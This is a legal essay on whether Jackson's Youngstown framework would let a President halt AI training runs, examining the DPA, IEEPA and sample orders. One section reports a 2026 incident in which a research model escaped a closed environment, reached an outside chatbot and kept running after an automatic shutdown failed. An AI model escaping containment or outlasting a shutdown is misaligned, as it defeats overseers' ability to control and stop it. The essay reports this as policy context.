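# Applying the Youngstown steel-seizure framework to a presidential order halting AI training

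## The steel seizure case and Justice Jackson's three categories

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), usually called the steel seizure case, the US Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from taking over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Court held that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him the power. Lawyers now use Justice Robert H. Jackson's concurring opinion more than any other part of the case. It sorts presidential acts into three categories according to whether Congress has authorised them, has neither granted nor denied the power, or has opposed them.

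A presidential order barring AI developers from starting or continuing training runs would cause the same kind of dispute. A training run is the computation that produces a model by using data to adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The developers, like the steel companies in 1952, might have broken no law, and the President would probably cite national security, as Truman did. But Truman seized the mills to keep them running, whereas a halt order would make companies stop training. This difference matters to some of the Justices' reasoning but hardly affects the rest.

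### From a wage dispute to Executive Order 10340

By the spring of 1952, American troops had been fighting in Korea for almost two years, and nearly every weapon contained steel. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defence and military aid since June 1950. It had also given the President powers over scarce materials, wages and prices in the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA).

The steelworkers' contract ran out on 31 December 1951, and the union gave notice of a strike. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that administered wage controls, and the union kept its members at work while the Board studied it. In March the Board recommended a raise averaging 13¼ cents an hour for 1952 and some changes in working conditions. The union accepted this as a basis for settlement. The companies would not settle without a price increase, which Truman put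 at $12 a ton and thought outrageous. On 4 April the union called a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

In a broadcast at 10:30 on the evening of 8 April, Truman warned that a stoppage would cut off shells and bombs for the soldiers in Korea, and he announced that the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, would take possession of the mills and operate them (Truman Library, 1952). He also explained why he had not used the Taft-Hartley Act, the labour law that Congress had passed over his veto in 1947. The Act let a President appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to forbid a strike for 80 days. Truman argued that the mills would stand idle for the week or two the board needed to report. He added that the union had already voluntarily delayed its strike for 99 days.

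Executive Order 10340, which Truman signed the same day, cited no particular statute. He based it on his authority under "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and on his position as President and Commander in Chief. Sawyer then ordered the companies' presidents to keep running their plants as managers for the government.

Truman reported to Congress the next morning. He called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and said he wanted it to end as soon as possible. He wrote again on 21 April, when the Senate was debating a bar on spending appropriated money to run the mills. He conceded that Congress "can, if it wishes, reject the course of action I have followed", but he wanted it to pass a constructive alternative rather than simply tell him no (both messages are at the Truman Library). Congress neither rejected the seizure nor passed an alternative. The companies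 had meanwhile sued Sawyer, and the case reached the Supreme Court within weeks. On 2 June 1952 the Court ruled against the seizure by six votes to three.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the President. Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the Constitution does not address such orders and that no statute gives the President a general power to issue them. Lawyers still accept the practice as part of the office. An order has legal effect only if the President is using a power that Article II of the Constitution gives him or one that Congress has delegated. Congress can delegate power in advance or ratify an order afterwards by passing a statute. In rare circumstances, its inaction can also amount to ratification.

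The requirement matters most when an order reaches outside the government. Executive-branch officials work for the President, so he can generally tell them how to do their jobs, but a steel company does not work for him. Truman therefore directed his order to Sawyer, who instructed the companies. They obeyed under protest and argued in court that Sawyer had no lawful power over their property. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, agreed that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". Issuing a formal order to a cabinet member could not give Truman authority over the mills if he had none to begin with.

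A halt order would work the same way. The President might direct the Commerce Department to forbid training runs above a certain size. Developers would have a legal duty to stop those runs only if the Department could point to a statute or to one of the President's own constitutional powers.

The source of the power also determines whether Congress can directly undo the order. As the National Constitution Center explains in *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*, Congress can pass a law overriding an order that rests on delegated power, but it cannot directly revoke one that rests on a power the Constitution gives to the President alone.

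### The three categories

Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General and wrote as someone who had advised a President in a crisis. He wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" depending on their relation to those of Congress. He called his three categories "a somewhat over-simplified grouping" of practical situations.

In category one, the President acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation, and "his authority is at its maximum" because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. Jackson said that a seizure under a statute would have the strongest of presumptions in its favour, and that the burden of persuasion "would rest heavily upon any who might attack it". If a court still rules against the President, it is usually because the federal government as a whole lacks the power. A developer challenging a halt order in this category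 would bear the burden of persuasion, and its best argument might be that the statute did not cover the order, which would take the case out of category one.

Category two covers cases in which Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, so the President can rely only on the powers of his office. Jackson called this "a zone of twilight", where the two branches may share authority or it may be unclear which of them has it. Congress's "inertia, indifference or quiescence" may in practice enable or even invite the President to act. Jackson assigned no burden of proof in this category. He expected the result to depend more on "the imperatives of events and contemporary imponderables" than on legal theory, which gives lawyers little guidance. His example was Abraham Lincoln, who suspended the writ of habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court examine his detention) when the Constitution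 did not say which branch could do so. Congress ratified the suspension in 1863.

Category three covers a President who acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and Jackson wrote that he can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus any powers Congress has over the matter. A court can uphold him only "by disabling the Congress from acting upon the subject". He must therefore show not only that he has some authority in the field but that his power is exclusive, meaning that Congress cannot control how he uses it. Jackson wanted courts to treat any such claim with caution, since accepting it takes the subject away from Congress for good.

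No other Justice joined this opinion, and a lone concurrence does not ordinarily bind later courts. But Supreme Court majorities have adopted Jackson's scheme in cases including *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) and *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). In *Zivotofsky*, as *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power* notes, the Court called it "Justice Jackson's familiar tripartite framework". Chief Justice John Roberts also drew on it in *Trump v. United States* (2024), which concerned the immunity of former Presidents from prosecution. According to *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), Roberts defended his own three-part scheme in that case as flowing largely from Jackson's.

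### Why the seizure fell into category three

Jackson classified the seizure by elimination. He quickly ruled out category one because the government conceded that Congress had not authorised the seizure. Two statutes let the President take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. Its lawyers said that the DPA's procedure was too slow and complicated to use in such an emergency.

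Jackson needed more argument to rule out category two, which covers subjects that Congress has left open. He found that Congress had covered the seizure of private property with "three statutory policies inconsistent with this seizure". His footnotes, which FindLaw prints with the opinions, identify the statutes. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the President to seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory government order, but the government had placed no such orders with the mills. The DPA allowed condemnation, in which the government takes property through a legal proceeding and pays for it, but nobody had started one. The Taft-Hartley Act provided for boards of inquiry and court injunctions, but not seizure, when strikes endangered the general economy. Jackson reasoned that Truman, having used none of these statutes, could not claim that a gap in the law had forced or invited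 him to find his own method.

The Taft-Hartley Act hurt Truman's case most, because Congress had left seizure power out of it. Jackson referred readers to his colleagues for that history, and Justice Felix Frankfurter gave the fullest account in his concurrence. Since 1916 Congress had authorised seizures of industrial and transport facilities at least sixteen times, always with limits on time, occasion or procedure. The President's wartime seizure powers lapsed at the end of 1946, just after a winter of telephone and coal strikes, so the members who debated the 1947 bill knew what they were being asked to renew. The House voted by more than three to one against an amendment that would have let the President seize any industry where a stoppage threatened public health or security. Senator Robert Taft told the Senate that he would not put such a law on the books until an emergency arose, when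 Congress could pass one to fit. Under the Act as passed, a President whose 80-day injunction had run out was to report to Congress and make recommendations. Frankfurter concluded that Congress had refused the President seizure power "as though it had said so in so many words".

These laws and votes concerned seizure itself. Congress had decided when and how the government could take private property, and on what terms. In 1947 it had considered giving the President the power Truman later used, but declined. This record addressed Truman's action much more directly than a law on the same industry or national goal would have. Congress had also voted enormous sums for weapons made of steel, but the majority did not treat those votes as permission to seize the mills. For a halt order, the closest equivalent would be a statute saying when the government may stop a training run, or a recorded vote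 refusing the President that power. It is harder to say how far a court would go in inferring opposition to a halt from less specific evidence. *Youngstown* does not directly answer that question, because the majority did not need to rely on such evidence.

With category two ruled out, the government could win only by showing that seizing strike-bound industries lay within the President's domain and beyond Congress's control. Article II opens by giving "the executive Power" to the President, and government counsel read this as granting every executive power a government can have. Jackson doubted this because the drafters had gone on to list several specific powers, some of them trifling. He reasoned that the Commander in Chief clause put Truman in charge of the armed forces but did not make him commander of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants", and that the Constitution leaves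 the supply of the forces to Congress. He read the President's duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed as extending only as far as there is law to execute.

Jackson was sharpest on the remaining argument, that an emergency justified the seizure. The framers knew about emergencies, he wrote, and made almost no special provision for them, perhaps suspecting that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Congress could grant such powers by statute, and often had. In 1939 the Attorney General had counted ninety-nine separate grants.

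### How the other Justices would treat a ban

Black's opinion for the Court relied much less on existing statutes. He found none that authorized the order and concluded that the order was itself lawmaking. Like a statute, it gave reasons for a policy, set rules of conduct and empowered an official to issue further regulations. It directed "that a presidential policy be executed in a manner prescribed by the President". Black reasoned that because Congress could have adopted that policy, the President could not adopt it alone. Even if earlier Presidents had seized businesses without congressional authority, he added, Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make laws.

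This reasoning applies even more strongly to a halt order. A seizure at least resembles executive action, because officials take charge of particular property. An order forbidding companies to train models above a certain size is a general rule about private conduct, the kind legislatures ordinarily make. Black would require a statute, however dangerous the technology or brief the halt.

Justice William Douglas shared Black's conclusion but relied on a narrower argument. He reasoned that a seizure takes property, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for it, and only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can authorise the taking. That argument does not apply neatly to a ban that leaves a company in possession of its computers. But Douglas also held that deciding to apply the force of law to private parties is legislative, which would cover a halt to AI training.

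Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but called the subject "more complicated and flexible" than Black had suggested. He considered how Presidents had acted as well as what statutes said. In his view, a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" that Congress has long known about and never questioned can become part of what "executive Power" means. His model was *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), in which the Court upheld a President's temporary withdrawal of public land from private claims. Presidents had made such withdrawals 252 times over 80 years. Frankfurter found only three comparable peacetime seizures of factories, all between June and December 1941, which he considered far too few to establish such a practice.

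One of the three was awkward for Jackson because, as Attorney General, he had defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in California. He now distinguished that seizure on the grounds that the plant held government property and had binding defence contracts, and that its owners had all but consented. In any case, he declined to be bound as a judge by what he had argued as an advocate.

Someone defending a halt order before Frankfurter would therefore need a record of Presidents forbidding private companies to carry on lawful research or production while Congress knew and did not intervene. *Midwest Oil* would not provide that record. Frankfurter stressed that the land in that case belonged to the United States, while the steel order reached into commerce, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. He expressly left open what a President could do if there were no legislation on the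 subject at all, or if a seizure were short and would end automatically unless Congress approved it. A halt for a few weeks, with an expiry date and a request for legislation, would be closer to the second situation than to Truman's open-ended order.

Justices Harold Burton and Tom Clark also rested their votes on what Congress had done. Burton distinguished the steel dispute from an imminent invasion and from an emergency in which Congress "takes no action and outlines no governmental policy". Clark went further, according to the text that FindLaw reproduces. He wrote that the President must follow any procedures Congress has laid down for a type of crisis, but that where there are none, the President's power "depends upon the gravity of the situation". He took the first part of this rule from *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French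 ports and the Court refused to let the President extend the order to ships coming from them. On Clark's approach, evidence of danger could decide a case about an AI training halt if Congress had laid down no procedures for the crisis.

Five Justices signed Black's opinion, but only Black and Douglas reasoned in a way that would invalidate every order to halt AI training that lacked statutory authority. The other four Justices in the majority relied on what Congress had said about government seizure of private industry, which it had addressed extensively by 1952.

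Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, read the same statutes as supporting Truman. Congress had told the President to arm the troops and to hold down prices. A shutdown would wreck the first programme, and winning over the companies with a price increase would wreck the second. Truman had seized the mills to save both until Congress could act, had reported to Congress at once and had promised to abide by its decision. No statute prohibited seizure, and Vinson thought it odd to infer a prohibition from laws that allowed seizure in less pressing cases. He also cited many precedents, from Lincoln's seizure of railway and telegraph lines to Roosevelt's wartime seizures. He even claimed *Midwest Oil* as support, since the President there had acted to preserve a matter for Congress despite an express statute.

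The two sides disagreed about how broadly to describe the subject on which Congress had legislated. The majority asked what Congress had decided about seizing property, while Vinson asked what Congress was trying to achieve and whether the seizure served that goal. Vinson's approach is more favorable to a President, who can nearly always claim that an emergency measure protects some statutory goal.

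A halt order would still not automatically pass Vinson's test. He emphasised that Truman was preserving the status quo to protect programmes Congress had already enacted, not acting "solely on the basis of his own notions of the public welfare". A President who stopped AI training would have to name the programme that the halt protected. Like Truman, he could argue that he was preserving the status quo until Congress decided. The developers would reply that training was the status quo and that the order ended it.

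## Describing the halt order before classifying it

A President could halt AI training in ways that have little in common legally. He could forbid it, take over the data centres and switch them off, require a company to get a licence, or withdraw the government's money and computers. Jackson's categories depend on what Congress has done about the power the President uses, so a court would first have to identify that power.

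Six features of an order can change its category: the legal source it cites, what it does to a company's property, how many companies it binds, whether its target is domestic or linked to a foreign country, how long it lasts, and whether the President or an agency issues it.

### The legal source

The source of authority an order cites determines which statutes, if any, a court will read. When Truman seized coal mines in the 1940s, he relied on "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and also named a statute, section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, according to the Truman Library's *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*. His steel order contains the same general words but names no statute. Those words reveal very little, because the wartime executive orders all used them whether or not a statute supported them, as Frankfurter noted in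 the table of past seizures that the U.S. Supreme Court printed with his opinion.

If a halt order cites the Defense Production Act, a court reviewing it must decide whether that Act covers a halt. If the order cites only Article II of the Constitution, the court has no statute to interpret, and the government must defend the order as an exercise of the President's own powers. An order that cites a statute may still fall outside category one, because the statute may not cover AI training.

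### Seizing a plant and forbidding work

Truman's order left much of the steel business as it was. According to the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10340*, the existing managers stayed and kept collecting and spending money in their companies' names. The companies could still pay dividends and interest. But the Secretary of Commerce took possession of the plants to keep them running, and he would set the terms of employment, which the companies and the union had failed to agree on.

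A prohibition, unlike a seizure, leaves the company in control of its buildings, chips and staff. The company can still use the same computers to serve customers or train smaller models, but it must stop the work the order forbids.

Black likened Truman's steel order to a statute, and a general ban on large training runs would be more like one because it would do more to set rules of conduct. Truman's order mainly instructed a cabinet member and told the managers of listed plants how to operate under that official. A ban would tell private people what they may not do, and it would bind even companies founded after the President signed it. Black's examples of what Congress may do included regulating relations between employers and employees and fixing wages, which also set rules for private business.

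A ban also needs a means of enforcement. Sawyer could carry out the steel order by taking possession of the mills. An order that only forbids training has no effect on a developer who ignores it, unless a law punishes disobedience or a court orders the developer to comply. Congress defines federal crimes and sets the penalties for them. Douglas listed fines, imprisonment and seizure together as kinds of sanction, and he regarded the decision to impose sanctions as legislative.

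A general prohibition looks more like lawmaking than a seizure does. Government lawyers could reasonably reply that a ban burdens the company less, because a pause leaves the owners in charge of their property. Frankfurter thought Congress regarded seizure as so drastic that it attached safeguards to every grant of the power. The difference may also help the government argue that Congress's refusal to allow seizures is weak evidence that it would refuse pauses. But a lighter burden does not make a ban less like a law, just as a speed limit takes nobody's car away and legislatures still have to enact it.

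A President could also seize a data centre to shut it down. Training would stop as it would under a ban, but the government would be using the power of seizure, which Congress had regulated closely before 1952, so *Youngstown* would apply more directly.

Withdrawing support raises different questions, because the government is deciding what to do with its own money and machines. Frankfurter's table shows that Roosevelt cited no statute when he seized three plants over labour disputes in the months before Pearl Harbor. Those orders relied on the companies' government contracts and on property the government owned in the plants or shipyards. An order ending AI training on a national laboratory's supercomputer would similarly rest on government ownership, and it would leave developers free to train elsewhere. Congress can still limit the President, for instance by requiring an agency to spend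 the money.

### Whom the order binds, for how long, and who issues it

An order to one company can apply an existing standard to particular facts, which is ordinary executive work. In *Executive Order 9473*, Roosevelt (1944) found that labour disturbances had interrupted production at the International Nickel Company's plants near Huntington, West Virginia, and that this would impede the war effort, so he authorised the Secretary of War to take over the plants. Frankfurter's table lists a statute as the basis for that order. A comparable AI order might stop one developer's training run after inspectors found that the model had broken out of its test environment, if a statute made that a ground for stopping it. An order banning every run above a certain size would instead set a standard of its own.

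An order that names companies applies a law only if Congress has supplied a rule for the order to apply to them. Truman's order ended with a list of more than 80 companies and their addresses, and Justice Black still called it lawmaking.

Foreign links matter because Presidents have more independent power in foreign affairs, and because some of the statutes a President might cite cover only exports or dealings that involve foreigners. Jackson would have given the President "the widest latitude of interpretation" in commanding armed force against the outside world, but not in turning that force inward over a lawful dispute between industry and labour. His distinction concerned military command, so it is of limited help with an order regulating research.

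The description also has to separate the order's target from the reason for it. An order that stops a company from sending its model's weights to a laboratory in another country has a foreign target, but one that stops American engineers from training the same model in Texas has a domestic target, even if the President issues it because of a rival abroad.

A short halt leaves Congress more room to decide the matter, and Frankfurter left open whether a brief seizure that ended automatically would be legal. Douglas, however, thought a week-long seizure was as complete a taking as a permanent one.

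A halt order's stated length matters less if an official can keep extending it. Truman set no end date for the steel seizure. The mills would go back to their owners when the Secretary of Commerce judged that government operation was no longer necessary and that the plants would run effectively without it. The seizures in Frankfurter's table varied widely in length. In 1942 the government held a General Cable plant in New Jersey for one week, but it held a machine company in South Boston from August 1942 until August 1945. If a halt order expires after 90 days, the President has to act again, in public, to continue it, which he need not do if the order lasts "until the danger has passed".

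The issuer matters because Congress often gives a power to a particular official and attaches conditions to it. Many of the seizure statutes that Frankfurter collected specified which agency would take the property or who would decide whether a seizure was needed. Suppose a statute let the Commerce Department require licences after making certain findings. A Department order based on those findings would carry out Congress's instructions, while a presidential proclamation that skipped them might conflict with the statute. Who issues the order also affects how a developer can challenge it in court.

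Issuing the order through an agency does not create new authority. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a system in which developers would need government approval to train or release models, and concludes that Congress would have to pass legislation empowering agencies to run it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in 2026, which shows that a halt is technically practicable, whatever its legal form. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on the results. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it continued smaller-scale training.

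The second pause began after a research model reached an outside chatbot on 20 September from an environment that was supposed to be closed to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It described its controls that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on the post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

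Stopping the run on 20 September had taken much longer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That delay could be serious in an emergency but would hardly matter under an order that gave developers a day to comply.

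OpenAI's pauses show some of what the drafter of a halt order would have to decide. The August pause covered one kind of training, while the September pause also covered evaluations and the use of the most capable models with tools. The order would need to specify whether reinforcement learning counts, whether developers must stop runs already under way, and whether they may keep testing finished models. OpenAI was free to stop its own work, so its pauses are not evidence of whether a President could require a pause.

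The order would also need to specify when training could resume. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI promised to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". If a President used the same condition, the executive branch would decide when the halt ended, much as Truman's order let Sawyer decide when to return the mills.

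### Six sample orders

Four of the six sample orders below stop the same work for the same period, so any legal difference among them must come from the authority behind them. The other two are narrower.

| Order | Issuer and authority | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DPA order | The President, under the Defense Production Act | Stops all US training runs above 10^26 operations for 90 days |
| IEEPA order | The President, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Stops all US training runs above 10^26 operations for 90 days |
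| No-statute order | The President, under Article II alone | Stops all US training runs above 10^26 operations for 90 days |
| Agreement order | The President, to carry out an unratified agreement with China | Stops all US training runs above 10^26 operations for 90 days |
| Export order | The Commerce Department, under export-control law | Requires one company to get a licence before foreign staff may work on a training run |
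| Federal-resources order | The President, through instructions to federal agencies | Stops only training that the federal government funds or hosts |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute, lets the President block or prohibit certain foreign-linked transactions after declaring an emergency. The IEEPA order, however, applies to every US run above the threshold, including one that an American company carries out at home with American staff and money. The agreement order covers the same domestic runs, although it begins with a promise the President made to another country. That agreement is "unratified" because the Senate has not approved it as a treaty and Congress has not passed a statute putting it into effect.

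The export order might not stop any training. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States as an export, so a company could need a licence for its foreign staff. It could continue the run with its American staff while it waited, and would have to halt only if it could not manage without the foreign staff. A developer with enough money could also get around the federal-resources order by moving its work to private computers.

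The order's threshold of 10^26 operations and its 90-day duration are illustrative. The threshold refers to the arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. Ten thousand chips, each completing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. Jackson's scheme does not depend on whether the threshold is 10^26 or 10^25, and a halt of 80 or 100 days would raise much the same questions as one of 90.

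President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI brought this figure into federal policy by requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not forbid training such models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California used the same number in a law on the most advanced models, and it counts later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) towards the total. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets legal requirements, already relies on compute thresholds written into law.

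## Looking for a statute that authorises the halt

An order belongs in category one only if Congress authorised it, so the government's lawyers would start by naming a statute. A court would look for a verb that grants the power, such as "allocate" or "prohibit", and for the things to which the President may apply it. It would also check what he must find or declare before using the power, and whether Congress excluded anything from it. An order can fail on any of these points. The steel seizure fell outside category one because the government had not met the statutory conditions.

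Jackson's category one includes implied authorisation, and a President can often find a statute broad enough to cover an order. The major questions doctrine now makes that harder, because courts want clear authorisation from Congress before they read a statute to grant a power of vast economic or political significance. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA, and Chief Justice Roberts reviewed the leading cases on the doctrine. In 2022 the Court had refused to let a workplace safety agency impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people under a law about "safe and healthful working conditions". In 2023 it had refused to treat a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt. In both cases, the wording of the statute could have supported the government's reading.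 A halt to every large training run in the country would probably count as major too, even for 90 days, so a loosely worded statute might not be enough.

### The DPA order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act with seven titles and has let four of them lapse. Title III, one of the three still in force, provides for loans, purchases and subsidies, none of which can force a company to stop work. The remaining possible sources of authority are the power to gather information in Title VII and the powers over contracts and resources in Title I.

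The information power is the only one of these that a President has used to regulate AI developers. Biden's 2023 order did not name the provision it relied on, but *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the legal research institute LawAI, identifies it as section 705, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Developers had to report on their training runs and security, on who held their models' weights, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. This was an aggressive use of the section, which the Commerce Department had mostly used for one-off surveys of industries important to defence. It had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Critics objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction. LawAI found that argument legally dubious against a reporting rule. It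 would be much stronger against a halt, because the power to obtain information about a training run does not include the power to stop it.

Under the priorities power in Title I, the President can require a company to accept a defence contract it is capable of performing, and to perform it before its other work. The government uses this power routinely. A President might try to use it to stop training by ordering so much computing for defence that a developer had no chips left. LawAI describes a milder version, in which the government would order companies that fail a licensing standard to put other work ahead of dangerous models. Both plans need genuine orders and money to pay for them. The sample DPA order only directs developers to stop and buys nothing, so the priorities power does not support it.

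The most serious attempt to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company also sought to compel supply rather than halt it. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two demands the government might have made. The first was for the existing model without the contractual restrictions, and he thinks the breadth of Title I arguably favoured the government on that demand. The second was for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, which looks more like an order for a new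 product. Commerce Department rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply.

The government has usually used the Act to get more from companies, and Hegseth likewise wanted more from Anthropic, but a President ordering a halt wants less. Rozenshtein argues that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products, and a ban on making the product is far from priority access.

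### Can the President "allocate" a data centre to nothing?

The best argument for the DPA order rests on the second half of Title I's main provision, which lets the President allocate facilities, as well as materials and services, in the manner, on the conditions and to the extent he judges the national defence needs. The Act defines facilities to cover buildings and services relating to their use, which fits a data centre well. Its definition of national defence has grown to include protecting critical infrastructure. According to LawAI, guidance from the committee that coordinates the Act's use lists terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics among the dangers Title I can address, and a President halting AI training might cite all three.

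Government lawyers could add that allocating a scarce thing to some uses always means denying it to others. During the Korean War, officials rationed copper and aluminium between military and civilian production, and a manufacturer who received no copper had to stop making copper goods. The Commerce Department's rules also provide for allocation directives that stop production of an item or forbid the use of particular facilities. On this reading, a directive that barred data centres from hosting training runs above 10^26 operations would be an allocation that excludes one use.

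The developers answer that an allocation has to send the resource somewhere. Officials kept copper from civilian factories because arms factories needed it. Under the DPA order, nobody else gets the computers. The order would let a developer run smaller models on them, rent them out or leave them switched off. The President issued it because the product may be dangerous, not because computing is in short supply. The same Commerce rules treat allocation as a fallback for shortages that priority contracts cannot solve.

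The findings that Title I requires also concern shortage. Before using it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that meeting defence needs without such control would disrupt the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these as general conditions on Title I. The government might reply that banning one use of a material does not control its distribution. Even so, a President who made these findings about AI chips would be claiming that the government needs the chips while ordering their owners not to use them for their most demanding work.

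An order reserving computing power for military use would have a better chance. Suppose the Pentagon needed huge amounts of computing power to defend the country's networks against an attack, and the President reserved the largest clusters for that job for 90 days. Training would stop because the machines were in use. The order would respond to a shortage and direct the computing power to a specific user, though a court might suspect a pretext if the reserved machines sat idle.

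Past practice gives the government little help. LawAI reports that nobody has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, but Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. The clearest pandemic example is an April 2020 rule in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency relied on the allocations power to hold back exports of masks and gloves. The rule is some precedent for a prohibition, because it barred private companies from doing something otherwise lawful. But the agency wanted the masks for American hospitals and was not trying to stop anyone from making them.

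Title II of the Act once gave the President a stronger power, to requisition equipment, materials and facilities and condemn land, with compensation. It was one of the three statutes that Jackson said weighed against Truman's seizure. Congress let Title II lapse on 30 June 1953, and no part of the Act now lets the government take over a data centre in order to close it. The lapse also affects how to read "allocate" in Title I. Congress had put taking property and allocating it in separate titles, and had required compensation for the taking. A President who claimed that allocating a facility included taking possession of it would be using Title I to recover a power that Congress had let lapse. A ban on training that leaves the owner in possession avoids that objection, but it still needs statutory language that authorises a ban.

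The major questions doctrine makes the government's task harder. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent in *Learning Resources* lists four considerations that the Court has used to decide whether a broadly worded statute is clear enough:

- whether officials are claiming a new power under an old statute;
- how earlier administrations read the statute;
- whether the action falls within the official's usual work;
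- whether the wording is obscure.

The DPA order is weak on the first two, because the Act dates from 1950 and no President has read it as a power to stop research. It is stronger on the others. The Act gives the President the job of directing industry for defence, and the allocations power is in its central provision. Rozenshtein accepts that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion. But "allocate" does not naturally mean "forbid", and a government relying on the word for something this large would need its meaning to be plain. The DPA order would therefore probably fall outside category one, although the reserved-computing version might stay inside it.

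If a court did accept the DPA order, the government could enforce it through the Act's own criminal penalties. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. That risk gives a developer a strong reason to stop training before suing.

Most of the Act's powers were also due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December. A 90-day halt ordered on 5 December would run until 5 March, so after the first six days it would depend on Congress extending the Act again. In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and allow the President to use Title I's priorities power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. No senator had introduced a companion bill when the Congressional Research Service described it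 in August. The committee's vote does not change the law, but it would be wise to declare an emergency before issuing a DPA order.

### The IEEPA order

IEEPA's wording suits a halt much better than a power to "allocate" does. Once the President has declared an emergency, he may "prevent or prohibit" the use of certain property and dealings in it, and training a model is plainly a use of chips and buildings. But the statute applies only to property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and the emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States.

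Whether the threat is foreign depends on why the President wants the halt. A fear that foreign spies will steal a new model's weights, or that hostile states will use the model for cyberattacks, would give him a plausible foreign source. A foreign source is harder to identify if he fears that the model itself will escape control. When OpenAI's research model got out of its closed environment in September 2026, the source of the trouble was the company's own experiment. If a President could meet the foreign-source requirement by arguing that a race with China pushes American companies to take such risks, the requirement would exclude very little, because almost any domestic industry faces foreign competition.

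Courts have usually been reluctant to second-guess a declaration of emergency, and in the tariff litigation the government argued that they may not review one at all. The Supreme Court did not need to decide that question. IEEPA separately requires the President to use its powers only to "deal with" the declared threat. In 2025 the Court of International Trade held that tariffs imposed over drug trafficking failed this test because they pressured foreign governments without acting on the drugs. The Supreme Court did not address that ruling, and Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, called the argument insubstantial. A halt might pass the test if the declared threat is theft, because a model that is never trained cannot be stolen, but it would not act directly on a model being trained in Beijing.

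The property requirement is harder for the government to meet, though it is easily met if a developer rents its computers from a foreign owner. A chip made in Taiwan is a weaker case because the manufacturer has no obvious interest left once an American company has paid for it. Foreign investment is a more promising basis. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court read "interest" to include beneficial interests as well as legal title, and so upheld the freezing of an Illinois charity's assets. The government could argue that a Gulf investment fund with a stake in an AI company has a beneficial interest in the company's computers.

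If one foreign shareholder is enough, IEEPA covers the property of nearly every large American company, and a President could regulate most of the economy by declaring an emergency. A court that applies the major questions doctrine would want clear evidence that Congress meant this. The sample order would also bind a developer with no foreign money, staff or machines, where there is no foreign interest for IEEPA to apply to. The President could limit the order to training runs with a proven foreign link, but other runs could then continue, and companies could restructure to avoid the halt.

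### Informational materials and the TikTok rulings

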